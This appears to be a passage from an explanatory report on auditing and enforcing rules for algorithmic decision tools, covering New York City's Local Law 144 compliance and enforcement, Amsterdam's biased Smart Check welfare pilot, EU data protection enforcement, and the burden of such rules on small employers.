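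For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required audit reports and candidate notices as if they were applying for jobs. They checked 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had posted a report. The sample came mostly from companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so employers of cashiers may behave differently.

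The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it decided.

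An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Employers also had a reason not to publish. A bad ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level. The published reports therefore probably overrepresent tools with good ratios. The reports also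 left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small to measure reliably, and most of those groups were indigenous.

### Checking the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In the December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

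*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the state's auditors phoned the city's hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a perfect hotline would have received few complaints, because candidates who have seen no notice don't know there is anything to report.

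The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible cases where a company's auditor was not independent. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could show how many employers had failed to publish a required one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence means little, given how the department had looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and have employers demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the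 state's auditors concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers, so both have a commercial reason to tell companies that stricter enforcement is coming. The audit is stronger evidence that enforcement failed in the past than that it will improve. A later state audit of the AI used by New York City's agencies again criticised the city for relying on self-reporting, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

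### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam, by contrast, tried hard to check its own software and let outsiders check it too. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a tool to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. That year, it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents for possible childcare benefit fraud. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

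Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, the city carried out data protection and human rights assessments. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff also received training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

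Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

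The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on real applications without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

How unfair the model looked depended on the measure used. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives these results for the original version.

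| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false flags. This widened the gap in the last row, and full-time parents became even more likely to be wrongly flagged.

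In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the adjusted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch people were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm.

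The evidence for the reversed bias is weaker than it sounds. If the model flagged 10% of the 1,600 applicants and half of those flags were wrong, 80 people were wrongly flagged. If equal numbers of women and men applied, a split of 44 women and 36 men would give a 22% difference, which could easily happen by chance. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable on statistical grounds. But he also admitted that the city couldn't definitely say the tool wasn't discriminating, and more testing would have meant investigating more people because the tool had flagged them. The tool's failure to outperform caseworkers was a good enough reason by itself to stop.

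Stopping the project didn't make the process fair either, because the city went back to using caseworkers, and it had already measured bias in their decisions. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The pilot also shows how hard it is to audit even a cooperative organisation. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual cases, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Other auditors could copy this arrangement, but they would have to trust the organisation's figures. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, partly because it couldn't recreate its original split of training and test data.

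Some basic facts about the pilot remain unclear. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry lists planned dates of April to July. The two journalistic accounts, which come from the same investigation, disagree about whether a caseworker screened each application alongside the model. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the tool as "out of use" but doesn't mention that the pilot failed. It still says that the tool judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

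### Who can enforce the rules

Amsterdam stopped voluntarily. When an organisation won't, several bodies can act, and they depend on one another.

An applicant can ask for their own score, but seeing a pattern takes many scores. A campaign group can collect 200 and notice that applicants with poor spelling did badly. Under the GDPR, people can authorise such a group to complain on their behalf, as the Uber drivers did. The data protection authority can then demand the employer's logs, inspect its offices, order it to stop the scoring and fine it. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted guidelines on how fines relate to authorities' other corrective powers. Fines go to the state, so applicants who want compensation have to sue, which they can do without waiting for the authority.

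Unions and works councils can act earlier than any of these. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before adopting guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines that AI helped to draw up. A works council could therefore refuse the honesty threshold before the employer uses it to reject anyone. But its members represent current employees and may care less about applicants.

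Journalists cannot give orders, but they sometimes ask questions that nobody else has asked. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its sixth joint action, which will start during 2027. National data protection authorities can choose whether to join. Those that do will focus on candidates' right not to face solely automated decisions, and the related right of access, when employers use software to screen them.

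The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* lists public bodies' use of cloud services and the right of access among the subjects of previous actions. The new action on recruitment won't necessarily lead to fines. In an earlier action, authorities could either open enforcement cases or collect facts and decide later whether to follow up, according to a text on amministrativo.it. They compared their findings in the second half of the year and then drafted a joint report. On that timetable, a report on recruitment might not appear before 2028. The new action could still matter a great deal, because authorities would ask many employers about their tools without waiting for rejected applicants to complain.

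### Small firms and weak enforcement

Employers can fairly object that all this takes a lot of work. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two assessments in one 64-page form. A company with thousands of staff can give it to its lawyers, but in a company with 12 employees, the owner may have to fill it in.

Free software helps a little. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a desktop program from Catalonia's data protection authority that rates the risk to each affected right. The Commission also plans to put its Article 27 questionnaire online as an automated tool. Neither program can measure how often a small employer's hiring tool is wrong.

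The employer can't find that out by itself either. With 40 applicants, the honesty tool would flag about three people, far too few to calculate an error rate, let alone one for each group. The vendor can combine results from many clients, so it makes sense for the vendor to pay for one thorough test and for an independent body to check it. New York already allows employers to pool their data for an audit. The small employer would then only have to confirm that its own applicants and use of the tool resemble those in the test.

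Other safeguards require very little work from a small firm because the work grows with the number of applicants. Reading three flagged applications takes half an hour, the software can log the scores automatically, and a proper notice takes no more work than a vague one. There is a good case for shortening the 64 pages, but hardly any for letting a small firm skip the review, because a rejected applicant loses just as much when the employer is small.

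Weak enforcement changes this calculation by making the rules expensive mainly for companies that obey them. If an audit costs *C*, the penalty for skipping it is *F* and the chance of being caught is *p*, an employer that cares only about money will comply when

*p* × *F* > *C*

In New York, the highest fine for a single violation that lasts a year is $547,500. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer would save money by complying only if its chance of being caught were above 3.7%. If publishing a bad result also added $100,000 in expected legal costs, the chance would have to be above 22%. The real chance was probably far below either figure, since there were only two complaints in two years and the hotline misdirected most callers. Many employers obey the law for other reasons, but they then compete with companies that saved money by not complying.

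The law could require every employer that considers itself exempt to record why in a few sentences, and the authority could inspect some employers at random. This would be a better use of the same effort than adding more paperwork, which wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose the authority picks 200 employers out of 10,000 and finds that 60 use a tool that should have had an audit but didn't. It can then estimate that about 30% of all 10,000 are breaking the law, give or take six or seven percentage points. Students searching company websites couldn't produce this estimate, however many took part, because they can't see which employers use the software. The authorities in the 2027 joint action could produce a similar estimate for Europe if they chose some of the employers at random and asked each for its logs.
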